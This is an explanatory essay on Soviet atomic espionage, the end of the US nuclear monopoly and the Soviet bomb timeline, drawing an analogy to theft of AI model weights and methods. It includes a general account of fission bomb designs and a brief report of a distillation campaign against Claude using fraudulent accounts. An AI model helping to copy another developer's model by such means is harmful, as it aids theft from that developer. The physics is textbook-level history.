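# Atomic espionage, the end of the US nuclear monopoly, and what they suggest about leaked AI models

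## What was the US nuclear monopoly, and why compare it to leaked AI models?

The US nuclear monopoly was the period from July 1945 to August 1949 in which only the United States had atomic bombs. It ended when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb, whose design spies inside the wartime bomb programme had passed to Moscow. How much time the spying saved and how it changed Soviet and American behaviour are both open to argument. Writers on artificial intelligence have returned to the episode because a handful of mostly American companies now hold AI models that rivals, especially Chinese ones, would like to copy. These writers want to know whether such copying would make the rivalry between the United States and China more stable or more dangerous.

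### From Trinity to the Korean War

The Manhattan Project, a secret programme that the US Army ran with British help, built the first atomic bombs. On 16 July 1945 its scientists set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert. American bombers dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a US Department of Energy history, puts the dead at 140,000 in Hiroshima by the end of 1945 and 70,000 in Nagasaki by January 1946. Japan surrendered on 14 August. Six days later Stalin signed a decree that turned a small Soviet research effort into a crash programme (Holloway, *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*).

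Some leaders of the American project expected the US monopoly on the bomb to be short. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of its senior scientific administrators, advised that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They thought only an international agreement that ruled out secret research and surprise attack could provide safety. Gosling traces the Baruch Plan, the formal American proposal for international control of atomic energy, to their advice.

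The plan began as a report that a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, finished in March 1946. Its central idea came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. An international authority would own the materials and plants that could be used to make bombs, so that control would not depend mainly on inspecting national programmes. Bernard Baruch, a presidential adviser whom Truman chose as negotiator, added penalties for violators that no member of the UN Security Council could veto, and presented the result to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, each only after the corresponding part of international control was working.

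Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order by banning the bomb first and discussing enforcement afterwards, while keeping the veto. Moscow argued that no negotiation could be fair while one party could use its monopoly to coerce the others. Neither government changed its position. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat said privately that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference, which suggests that better drafting would not have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, also conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail, though they warn that historians have written much less about the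 Soviet side than about the American one.

With agreement gone, the monopoly would last until Soviet engineers finished their work, unless someone stopped them by force. Then events came quickly:

- **29 August 1949.** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. By Holloway's account this was twenty months behind the Soviet government's own target and several years ahead of what the CIA thought probable.
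- **9 September.** The CIA's director gives Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. An article on History News Network puts the test one to four years ahead of analysts' expectations.
- **23 September.** Truman makes the news public. His statement, which the Truman Library (1949) reproduces, stresses that his government had always allowed for other countries getting the bomb.
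- **1 November and 28 December.** The Soviet Union has enough plutonium for a second bomb, then for a third.
- **27 January 1950.** Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, signs a confession in London that he gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.
- **30 January.** Stalin lets the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, know that he will now help with an attack on South Korea. In September the Soviet leadership had told Kim not to attack.
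- **31 January.** Truman announces that the United States will develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses an atomic bomb as its trigger.
- **April.** Truman receives NSC 68, a policy paper that calls for a rapid military build-up and warns of a possible Soviet surprise nuclear attack within four or five years.
- **June.** North Korea invades the South.

The plutonium dates show how little changed at first in military terms. One test ended the monopoly, but it did not bring nuclear parity, meaning rough equality in the ability to inflict nuclear damage. Fuchs's confession, Stalin's message to Kim and Truman's announcement all came within five days at the end of January 1950, but the dates alone do not establish that any of them led to another. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) sets the confession and the hydrogen bomb directive side by side, four days apart,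 and the same caution applies to that pairing.

### How an atomic bomb works

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. These two substances are called fissile materials because they can sustain that reaction. A lump that is too small loses too many neutrons through its surface to keep the reaction going. The critical mass is the amount at which each fission leads, on average, to one more. As the reaction heats the material, the material expands, and the reaction dies out with most of the fuel unused. A bomb therefore has to bring its critical mass together very fast and hold it there for an instant.

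There are two routes to such a bomb, and the hard part comes at a different place in each.

The hard part of building a uranium bomb is getting the material. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope the bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. The Manhattan Project did this in enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Once a country has enough uranium-235, the weapon is fairly simple. In a gun-type bomb, an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium into another, and together they exceed the critical mass. The Americans trusted this design enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test.

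Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors make it by bombarding uranium-238 with neutrons. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can then extract it from the spent fuel. At Hanford, the American plutonium works in Washington State, making a pound of plutonium took about 4,000 pounds of uranium, according to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*. A plutonium bomb is also much harder to build. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Science Behind the Atom Bomb* (2014) explains that reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-240, whose atoms split spontaneously. In a gun-type bomb, this would start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle.

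The answer was the implosion design, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Critical mass falls with the square of density, so doubling the plutonium's density cuts the mass needed to a quarter. Nobody at Los Alamos could be sure the squeeze would be even enough, so the plutonium bomb needed the Trinity test.

The first Soviet bomb was an implosion bomb. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's good uranium ore. Assadi points out in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* that the poor ore left to the Soviet Union was good enough for breeding plutonium but would have made separating uranium-235 slower and more expensive. The shortage pushed Soviet engineers towards plutonium implosion bombs, for which a stolen design was most useful.

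Even so, designing the bomb was a small part of the Manhattan Project. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, including $1.19 billion at Oak Ridge, $390 million at Hanford and only $74 million at Los Alamos. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) calculates that about 80 per cent went to the plants that made fissile material and 4 per cent to the laboratory that designed the bombs, and says the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one. Oppenheimer had told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

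So no spy could spare Stalin most of the expense. But spying could save a great deal of time, which matters more here than money, by showing in advance which of several expensive methods worked. The 4 per cent share of the budget therefore understates how much effort spying could save.

### What can leak from an AI developer

A trained AI model consists of numbers called model weights, and the largest models have a vast quantity of them. The research organisation RAND describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Both training a model and running it afterwards require compute, which is processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips.

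AI leakage here means that a leading developer's AI capability spreads to a rival against the developer's wishes. It can happen in three ways.

A rival can steal a model's weights. This is the most complete kind of leak, since anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. RAND therefore calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

A rival can also steal methods, such as the training code, the choice of data, and the results of failed experiments. This comes closest to what the atomic spies did, because the thief learns how to build something but still has to build it. Some of the most useful know-how may not be on paper. Assadi's example is a researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing. This is a form of tacit knowledge, or skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

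The last way is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one and requires no break-in. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes leakage when a competitor does it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with all three, but its figures give an idea of the scale on which a company can try to copy a model by asking it questions.

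### Two readings of the precedent

People often compare AI to the bomb partly because the two raise a similar strategic worry. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state with sole possession of superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) could dominate every other state. They liken AI chips to uranium. They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed striking the Soviet Union before it grew strong, and they expect fear of an AI monopoly to tempt governments towards sabotage or attacks on datacentres. If they are right, it matters whether leaks make such a monopoly less likely, and what harm the leaks would do.

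People have drawn opposite lessons from the atomic case. One is that the spies removed a dangerous imbalance. Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist, contacted a Soviet agent in 1944, when he was nineteen. Half a century later he explained that he had been "worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" (The Spokesman-Review, *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*). A state with the only bombs can threaten others without fearing retaliation, and it has a reason to strike while its lead lasts. A second nuclear power removes both the freedom to threaten and the reason to strike. According to The Nation, the physicists Niels Bohr, Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat shared Hall's worry. But Bohr took his case to President Roosevelt and urged him to share information, so one can agree with Hall about the danger and still reject spying as the response.

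According to the other reading, the US monopoly restrained Stalin, and the spies made war more likely by helping him get the bomb sooner. Judge Irving Kaufman took this view on 5 April 1951, when he sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death for conspiracy to commit espionage. In his statement, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Sentencing of Ethel and Julius Rosenberg* (1951), he told them that their conduct "has already caused, in my opinion, the Communist aggression in Korea".

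Neither man was neutral, since Hall was defending his own past and Kaufman was justifying an execution. History News Network's *The Rosenbergs Were Blamed for Starting a War. It Wasn’t True* rejects Kaufman's claim in its title, and Holloway thinks the communist victory in China mattered more to Stalin than his own bomb did. But Kaufman's general argument could be right even if his example is wrong, just as Hall's could be right whatever his motives.

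The two readings imply nearly opposite policies for AI. If Hall was right, a leak from the leading American developer might reduce tensions, since China would have less reason to fear being dominated and less reason to attack datacentres to prevent it. Strict security at the laboratories could then do harm by widening the gap between the two countries. If Kaufman was right, a leak would embolden an authoritarian rival, and protecting model weights should be among any government's top priorities.

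Assadi adds a point that neither man considered. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend time on safety, but espionage shrinks that lead and worsens relations between the competitors, so someone who favors neither of them may still have reason to oppose it. Assadi also concedes that secrecy can make AI systems more opaque.

Kaufman's sentence contains two claims that need separate proof. One, that leakage sped the rival up, is about the Soviet bomb programme. According to Assadi, spying most likely hastened the bomb, though the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without it.

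The other claim is that the speed-up changed what governments did. That could be false even if the spies saved Stalin several years. If Stalin would have backed Kim anyway, and Truman would never have exploited a longer monopoly, then the espionage gave the Soviet Union the bomb sooner but had little other effect, and Hall and Kaufman were both wrong.

Cold War history alone cannot settle whether the same holds for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the early nuclear years are a single case, which one large shock could have changed, and they advise studying how the people involved reasoned more than how things ended. They also note a difference that bears on Hall's argument. The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state has a secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nobody has identified a comparable plateau for AI, so a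 rival that catches up through a leak might not stay level for long.

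## What did the atomic spies hand over, and why?

The spies gave the Soviet Union a description of the implosion bomb good enough to build a copy from, and extensive details on how to make uranium-235 and plutonium. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, with the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev, estimate that the spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* repeats this figure. Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees were Soviet spies.

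*Yellow Notebook No.1* (Vassiliev, 2007) gives the closest view of who supplied what. It contains extracts that Vassiliev copied by hand from KGB files between 1993 and 1996, so other historians cannot easily check them against the originals. *Alexander Vassiliev*, a page on a website that defends the accused spy Alger Hiss, quotes one historian's warning that the notebooks "should be used with caution". The warning seems fair, but on the atomic spies the notes broadly agree with Soviet cables that American codebreakers read separately, and with much of what Fuchs and Hall later admitted.

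### The bomb design

Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist and German communist who fled to Britain in 1933, had the best access and spied for the longest. British accounts tend to date his spying from 1942, but Vassiliev's notes include a memo from the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, that says the agency recruited him in August 1941, soon after he joined the British bomb project. By October 1943 the GRU had forwarded seven batches of his material, mostly theoretical calculations.

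He then moved to New York with a British delegation, and in August 1944 to Los Alamos. He specialised in implosion there, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Klaus Fuchs*. By this time he was working for the KGB, whose courier was an American chemist named Harry Gold. In June 1945 Fuchs gave Gold the design of the bomb and told him to expect a test around 10 July. In September he handed over another package, which Gold reported "fully covers everything".

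Theodore Hall approached the Soviets while on leave in New York in October 1944. He first tried a company that distributed Soviet films, whose director sent him to a journalist at a Russian-language newspaper. Hall gave the journalist a written report on Los Alamos and explained the gun-type bomb. In 1945 he sent more reports through a friend, Saville Sax, who copied one of them onto newspaper using milk as invisible ink. By June the KGB's New York office was sending Hall's data on the structure of the bomb to Moscow.

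David Greenglass was an army machinist at Los Alamos and the brother of Ethel Rosenberg. Julius Rosenberg recruited him through his wife, Ruth, in late 1944. Vassiliev's list of his material includes a plan of the laboratory with sketches of its buildings, a 22-page description of the bomb, and 33 pages on the bomb and on separating uranium, which Moscow marked "highly valuable". He also supplied part of the bomb's triggering mechanism. But in 1948 Moscow concluded that he had too little education to become a useful source again.

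George Koval worked at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, on the initiator, a small neutron source at the centre of the bomb that starts the chain reaction when the core is most compressed. Walton (2023) reports in *How Oppenheimer's atomic bomb secrets were really stolen by Soviet Russia* that after Koval's death in 2006, the Russian defence ministry said the initiator in the first Soviet bomb followed his specifications. This may well be true, but the claim comes from the state he spied for, which was honouring him at the time. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Curious Case of the KGB Plans for the First Atomic Bomb* (1998) suggests that Russian foreign intelligence had a similar motive in 1992 and published a set of wartime documents to improve the KGB's reputation.

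Historians know least about Oscar Seborer. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) present him as a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, alongside Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass. Historians have not yet found a record of what he passed on.

Fuchs and Hall both described implosion. Having two sources mattered a good deal because Moscow feared that the FBI might be planting a false design. The first Soviet bomb was to be a copy, so a false design could ruin it. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the leaders of the Soviet programme had reason to think they would be killed if a test failed.

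The two men's reports reached Moscow through different couriers. To plant a false design, the FBI would have had to control both men and keep their stories consistent in technical detail. If one of them had made an honest mistake, his report would probably have disagreed with the other's. According to a cable of 4 July 1945, the accounts of Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass mostly overlapped. Their agreement could not rule out a mistake by Los Alamos itself, since all three worked there and would have repeated it, but the Trinity test and the bombing of Nagasaki soon showed that the design worked.

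### Uranium, plutonium and the plants

Making fissile material took most of the Manhattan Project's money, so Moscow wanted to know how the Americans did it as well as how the bomb worked. Fuchs could help with this too, because he worked on gaseous diffusion in New York. This method separates the two kinds of uranium by forcing a gas through fine barriers, which the lighter kind passes through slightly faster. In March 1944 he gave Gold fifty pages. In spring 1945 he supplied data on electromagnetic separation, and Hall also reported on separation methods.

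Russell McNutt supplied drawings of the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. He was a civil engineer in New York with Kellex, the company designing the plant, and his contact was Julius Rosenberg. Vassiliev's notes record a blueprint for one section of the plant in February 1944 and a plan of the equipment in one building, with four pages of blueprints, in May 1945. Two KGB memos from 1944 describe McNutt as an unwitting source.

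The KGB badly wanted McNutt to take a job at Oak Ridge, where it had no working source. He refused because he liked his flat, had put $20,000 into a summer hotel, and would have earned only five dollars a week more. Moscow offered to make up the money and told its officers to appeal to his sense of civic duty, but he stayed in New York. Pruitt points out in an article for History.com that the move would have given McNutt access to more scientific data.

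Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked on the Canadian side of the project. He passed on information about the reactor at Chalk River and a 162-microgram sample of fissile uranium, far too little to use as fuel. A Soviet defector in Canada exposed him in 1945. He confessed in February 1946, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in May of that year (Kassimeris and Price, 2023, *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*).

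Britain was a better source than you would expect from its small share of the work. In November 1944 the KGB noted that most of its information about the American project still came from London, because the Americans sent their reports to British colleagues. American security officers could do little about thefts in Britain. One source in Cambridge, for example, borrowed a colleague's key to the library that held these reports, and the KGB made him a copy.

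The page count is a better measure of what the spies collected than of what Soviet scientists used. Around autumn 1945, KGB officers complained that up to 3,000 pages of their material were sitting barely used in the main Soviet atomic laboratory.

### What the United States published itself

On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the bomb project, which became known as the Smyth Report after its author, the physicist Henry Smyth. Officials thought that the public in a democracy should know about something so important, and that the Soviet Union would learn most of the contents anyway. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also wanted to make clear what its tens of thousands of former employees could and could not discuss.

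The table compares the report with what the spies supplied.

| Kind of information | In the Smyth Report | What the spies added |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | The general idea of a gun-type bomb; nothing on implosion | The implosion design from Fuchs and Hall, a description from Greenglass, and probably the initiator from Koval |
| Making fissile material | A general account of uranium separation and plutonium production | Calculations and technical data from Fuchs and Hall; reactor information from Nunn May |
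| Plant layouts | The scale of the plants, without working drawings | Blueprints from McNutt |
| Physical samples | None | Uranium from Nunn May; part of the trigger from Greenglass |

The report was still very useful to the Soviets. The historian Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, describes it as a checklist of the problems that a Soviet separation plant would have to solve. Readers could learn which methods might work and infer from the omissions that some others probably would not. Groves had concentrated on protecting the most advanced technical secrets. His critics replied that a general outline of the American programme would save a rival time, and Gordin thinks that in the late 1940s they were more right than wrong.

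The Smyth Report could also be shared more widely than the stolen papers. The KGB restricted its material to a few trusted people and disguised where it came from to protect its sources. A published book could go to the thousands of engineers and workers whom the Soviet project was drafting, and Gordin says it served them as a primer. The leak and the publication were therefore more useful together than either would have been alone, which makes it hard to say how much of the Soviet Union's progress to credit to spies.

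### The hydrogen bomb

After the war Fuchs returned to Britain to work at Harwell, the government's atomic research centre. In September 1947 he met a new KGB contact, Alexander Feklisov, in London and told him the working principle of the hydrogen bomb that Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller had been studying. In November he went to the United States with a British delegation. On 13 March 1948 he gave Feklisov documents on existing types of atomic bomb and on the hydrogen bomb. Over the next year he handed over material on reactors, plutonium extraction, and the bombs the United States had tested at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll.

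The hydrogen bomb material was not much use as a blueprint, because the design that Fuchs knew did not work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a working design in 1951, a year after Fuchs's arrest. Some historians nonetheless now rate Fuchs's contribution to the Soviet hydrogen bomb as significant. At the least, he told Moscow that leading American physicists took the weapon seriously, which was useful even if the details were wrong.

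Fuchs may have hidden his spying on the hydrogen bomb from the British. According to The New York Review of Books, Michael Perrin, the official who took down the technical side of his confession, had the impression that Fuchs was withholding nothing. But in 1960, over a meal in Moscow, Fuchs told KGB officers that he had confessed to passing them everything except the material on the hydrogen bomb. This is weak evidence, because he was keen for their approval.

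### Why they did it

Most of the spies acted from political conviction. Fuchs turned down $1,000 in February 1945. When Feklisov offered him £200 two years later, he kept half, saying he wanted to prove his loyalty. Greenglass did take money, but after his arrest newspapers quoted him as saying the United States should have given its Soviet ally the information. Walton finds a mixture of motives: communist belief, the thought that they were only helping an ally, and the view that no country should hold such a weapon alone.

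Hall came closest to a theory about the balance of power. When the journalist asked him in 1944 why he would reveal American secrets to Moscow, he said the Soviet Union was the "only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". Nobody could take the bomb away from the others, he said, so the Soviet Union should follow the bomb's progress. Then at a peace conference it "will not find itself in the position of a power subjected to blackmail". The argument is clear enough, though these are not exactly Hall's words, because the journalist wrote them down afterwards and they have since passed through Russian and back into English.

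In the 1990s, after the US government released the cables that exposed him, Hall defended himself on broader grounds. He suggested that without the Soviet bomb, the United States might have used atomic weapons against China in 1949 or the early 1950s. "If I helped to prevent that, I accept the charge," he wrote, though he granted that this was hypothetical. He could be right about this even if it was not his motive for spying.

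He certainly feared American dominance in 1944, so he did not invent that fear later. But at nineteen he did not trust the two powers equally. Taken literally, his statement implies that he would have preferred the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb, and that sharing it was second best. By the 1990s, preventing atomic war had replaced the preference for Moscow. He may have had a general fear of atomic war in 1944, but he could hardly have been thinking of a war with communist China, which did not yet exist.

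Fuchs explained himself differently. In his confession, an extract of which appears in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he called giving away the principle of the plutonium bomb "the worst I have done". In other passages, which The New York Review of Books prints, he described his belief that the Soviet Union would "build a new world". He also described "a controlled schizophrenia", in which he divided his mind into two compartments so that he could be a friend to his colleagues while he spied on them. After the war his doubts about Soviet policy grew until he could no longer be sure he was doing right. In these passages he does not present himself as correcting an imbalance between the powers.

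Fuchs's confession was not neutral either, because he still hoped to keep his job at Harwell and it helped to sound as if he had recovered his conscience. In 1960 he told the KGB instead that "bourgeois propaganda" had misled him into doubting the Soviet Union. In both accounts he spied because he believed in the Soviet cause and wavered when that belief weakened, so this is the most credible part of his story.

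Both men also played down how they began. Hall later said he had set out only to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb project existed, and Fuchs said much the same in his confession. If either man really started with that aim, he soon went beyond it. Hall handed over a technical report at his first meeting with the journalist and offered to keep Moscow informed about experiments. The GRU was sending on Fuchs's material by 22 September 1941, within about two months of recruiting him.

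So the idea that the spies wanted to end a dangerous monopoly partly fits Hall, but it fits Fuchs much less well. Fuchs handed over more information, over a longer period.

### Why security failed

According to FBI Studies (2014), the Manhattan Project's security officers recorded 1,500 leaks, 200 acts of sabotage and 100 confirmed cases of espionage from 1943 to 1945. They maintained that their work had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of project information", but they overlooked the possibility that an ally might be the main thief.

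Groves's priorities were part of the trouble. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the project's secrecy had three aims: to stop spies from Germany and the other Axis powers, to stop spies from allied countries, and to keep both the project's own scientists and American politicians from learning too much. It failed only against allied spies. Groves was particularly afraid that Congress would discover the enormous budget and cut it off. He said after the war that his security staff had mainly looked for leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. The FBI and army intelligence, which disliked each other, also split responsibility for catching spies.

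The project also needed people whom a stricter system would have turned away. Kassimeris and Price write that Britain cleared a significant number of scientists with communist sympathies because winning the war came first. Fuchs got his clearance despite some concern at MI5, the British security service, after his superior Rudolf Peierls vouched for him. Walton notes that MI5 had no firm evidence that he was a communist, only that he was against the Nazis. Fuchs knew that the Gestapo's file on him might contain better evidence, so in February 1945 he asked that Soviet forces search its offices in Kiel and Berlin and destroy the file before anyone else found it.

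Sympathy for the Soviet Union also made colleagues less likely to report a spy. Early in 1945 a physicist who shared Hall's room at Los Alamos complained that the bomb was being kept secret from Moscow. Hall hinted that he had already done something about it. According to the account that reached the KGB, the roommate became frightened and moved out two weeks later, but Hall was confident that the man would not inform on him.

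Tighter security had some effect when it came. In October 1945 the FBI detained one of the KGB's American agents for three days, and Moscow suspended contact with Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Rosenberg and Gold. Fuchs went back to Britain the next year, missed his contacts in London, and did not meet a KGB officer again until September 1947. Fuchs, the most valuable atomic spy, was therefore out of direct contact for nearly two years, but he had already delivered the bomb design.

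### How the Venona cables exposed Fuchs

On 1 February 1943, the US Army's codebreakers began a small secret effort, later named Venona, to read encrypted Soviet diplomatic cables, according to Benson's history of the programme. The Soviets encrypted each message with a page of random numbers, and the cipher would have been unbreakable if they had used each page only once. But they duplicated some pages during the war, which gave the codebreakers a way to decrypt messages.

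The codebreakers first produced readable text in 1946 and found that many of the supposedly diplomatic cables were reports from spies. According to *Venona* (Haynes and Klehr, 2017), one of the first cables they read, from 1944, showed that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the atomic bomb project. The cables usually used cover names for sources, so investigators still had to identify each person.

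In 1949 MI5 learned that a member of the British team in the United States, code-named REST and later CHARLES, had passed documents to the Soviet Union in 1944. It quickly narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls, and the details in the cables about the spy's background and movements fitted Fuchs better. MI5 had watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 and found nothing, because he was out of contact with the KGB at the time.

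Neither government wanted to reveal in court that it could read Soviet cables, so MI5 needed Fuchs to confess. Its interrogator, William Skardon, told him that MI5 was certain of his guilt but not how it knew, and let him believe that he might stay at Harwell if he admitted it. Fuchs confessed after several interviews. Police arrested him on 2 February 1950, and on 1 March, after a 90-minute trial, a judge sentenced him to fourteen years. According to a catalogue note by The National Archives, the conviction rested solely on his confession.

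The KGB tried to work out who had betrayed Fuchs. A list of possible causes in its file from February 1950 names Gold, several German communists and members of Fuchs's family, but does not mention the cables. The KGB had also made the damage worse by taking shortcuts. In June 1945 it sent Gold to collect material from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip. After Fuchs confessed, investigators found Gold, who led them to Greenglass, and Greenglass led them to the Rosenbergs.

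Hall had used other couriers. One of the cables gave his real name, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him. The US government had no evidence it was willing to show a court, so it let him go.

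## How much sooner did espionage bring the Soviet bomb?

Most estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union fall between one and two years. A few are higher, and one historian thinks the true figure could be close to zero. Hardly any include a calculation, and some cover Fuchs alone while others cover all the spies together.

### What the estimates rest on

In an early public estimate, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a magazine in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by between one and two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". This is a good reason for alarm, but how much time Fuchs saved depends on what Soviet engineers lacked as well as on what he knew.

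Five months later, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the gain at 18 months or more. Its report, *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), based this estimate on the American project, which it said would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the Americans had known early in the war what Moscow had learned by the end of 1945. For example, the United States built three plants to separate uranium-235, each using a different process, but after the war relied almost entirely on gaseous diffusion. Fuchs knew that process well, so he could spare Soviet engineers the effort of pursuing the other two.

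The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, however, so a shortcut in separating uranium would not have made it ready any sooner. The committee also counted Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who vanished behind the Iron Curtain in September 1950, but conceded that he might have passed on nothing before he left. In that case, he could not have hastened the first Soviet test, which took place a year earlier.

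The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had urged his government in 1942 to start work on a bomb, gave much the same estimate. In 1989 he told an interviewer, whose account Salon published, that the spies had saved one or two years at most. A few months later he said eighteen months or two years. Flerov had a motive to give a low figure, because he thought the secret service was claiming far too much credit for the scientists' work. He also said he had never seen any of the stolen material, so he could not explain how it had saved time.

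His colleague Yulii Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, did see some of it. In 1992 he acknowledged that the first Soviet device was a replica of the American one. But in *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the idea that intelligence officers deserve more credit for it than physicists do. In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, Shamberg (2001) draws mainly on Russian publications and cites several that put the time saved by using the American design at a year.

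Holloway's estimate of the time saved is among the highest. He writes in *Stalin and the Bomb*, as quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. People usually convert this into two or three years, though those dates fall between 16 and 40 months after the actual test. He bases his estimate mainly on the quality of Soviet science before the war. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, he says that Khariton and another physicist, Yakov Zeldovich, had calculated by 1941 that a uranium bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile material. They did not publish the result because Germany invaded. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Holloway's dates a subjective guess, but defers to them a little because nobody has studied the Soviet programme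 more thoroughly in English.

Recent writing on Fuchs tends to be more cautious. In *Catching Fuchs*, published in History Today, Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador in Moscow, mentions an estimate of six months to two years. An estimate for Fuchs alone ought to be lower than one for all the spies, since Hall would still have described the implosion design if Fuchs had kept quiet. In 1994, the Federation of American Scientists gave a figure of about two years for the Western spies as a group, "according to some estimates".

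The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because later writers probably repeated earlier ones and most of the figures are judgements by people who could see only part of the programme. A better test of the figures is to ask what Soviet engineers were waiting for in 1949.

### From the decree to the test

The Soviet project was still small in the spring of 1945. Holloway estimates that it employed at most about 1,000 people, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more. The decree of 20 August put Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, in charge of a Special Committee that could give orders to any ministry. It also created a directorate to build and run the plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way.

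Money and labour could not immediately solve the shortage of uranium. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the Western allies controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply. Soviet geologists had barely looked for more. In April 1945 the mines in Soviet Central Asia had 565 workers, and donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore along mountain paths. Kurchatov needed about 50 tons of pure uranium for an experimental reactor, but the first ingot Soviet metallurgists had given him weighed little more than a kilogram.

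In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton went to Germany to look for the remains of the German atomic project and found about 100 tons of uranium compounds. Khariton told Holloway that Kurchatov estimated this find saved a year on the first reactor. Some writers credit the stolen bomb design with saving the same amount of time, but the Soviets got this uranium by searching a defeated country, not through espionage.

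In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. Eastern Europe soon became the main source of Soviet uranium. By Shamberg's figures, it supplied about 447 tons in 1948, compared with 136 from the Central Asian mines, and about 979 tons in 1949, compared with 200.

Kurchatov started the experimental reactor, F-1, in Moscow on 25 December 1946. It held 45 tons of uranium and about 400 tons of graphite, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. F-1 could make only enough plutonium for experiments, but it gave engineers the measurements they needed for a much larger reactor, which they had started designing in March 1946.

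The production reactor started up in the Urals in June 1948, at a site where prisoners, tens of thousands of them, did much of the building. It broke down several times, and engineers shut it for major repairs from January to late March 1949. (Holloway remembers a year-long closure, but Shamberg gives these dates.) Chemists had to dissolve the irradiated uranium to extract the plutonium, which made up one part in ten thousand of it. The extraction plant delivered its first product in February 1949, and in April metallurgists made an 8.7-gram piece of plutonium metal. They finished the two hemispheres for the bomb's core in early August, and the test followed on the 29th.

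Work on the bomb itself went on in parallel. In April 1946 the government founded a secret design laboratory at Sarov, about 400 kilometres from Moscow, and in June it ordered experimental bombs by September 1947. The deadline was unrealistic because the laboratory had only begun its research that spring. Its designers copied the American bomb because, as Khariton told Holloway, they were under pressure to be quick. The Nuclear Weapon Archive says that Beria insisted on the copy and gives its yield as 22 kilotons, equivalent to 22,000 tons of TNT.

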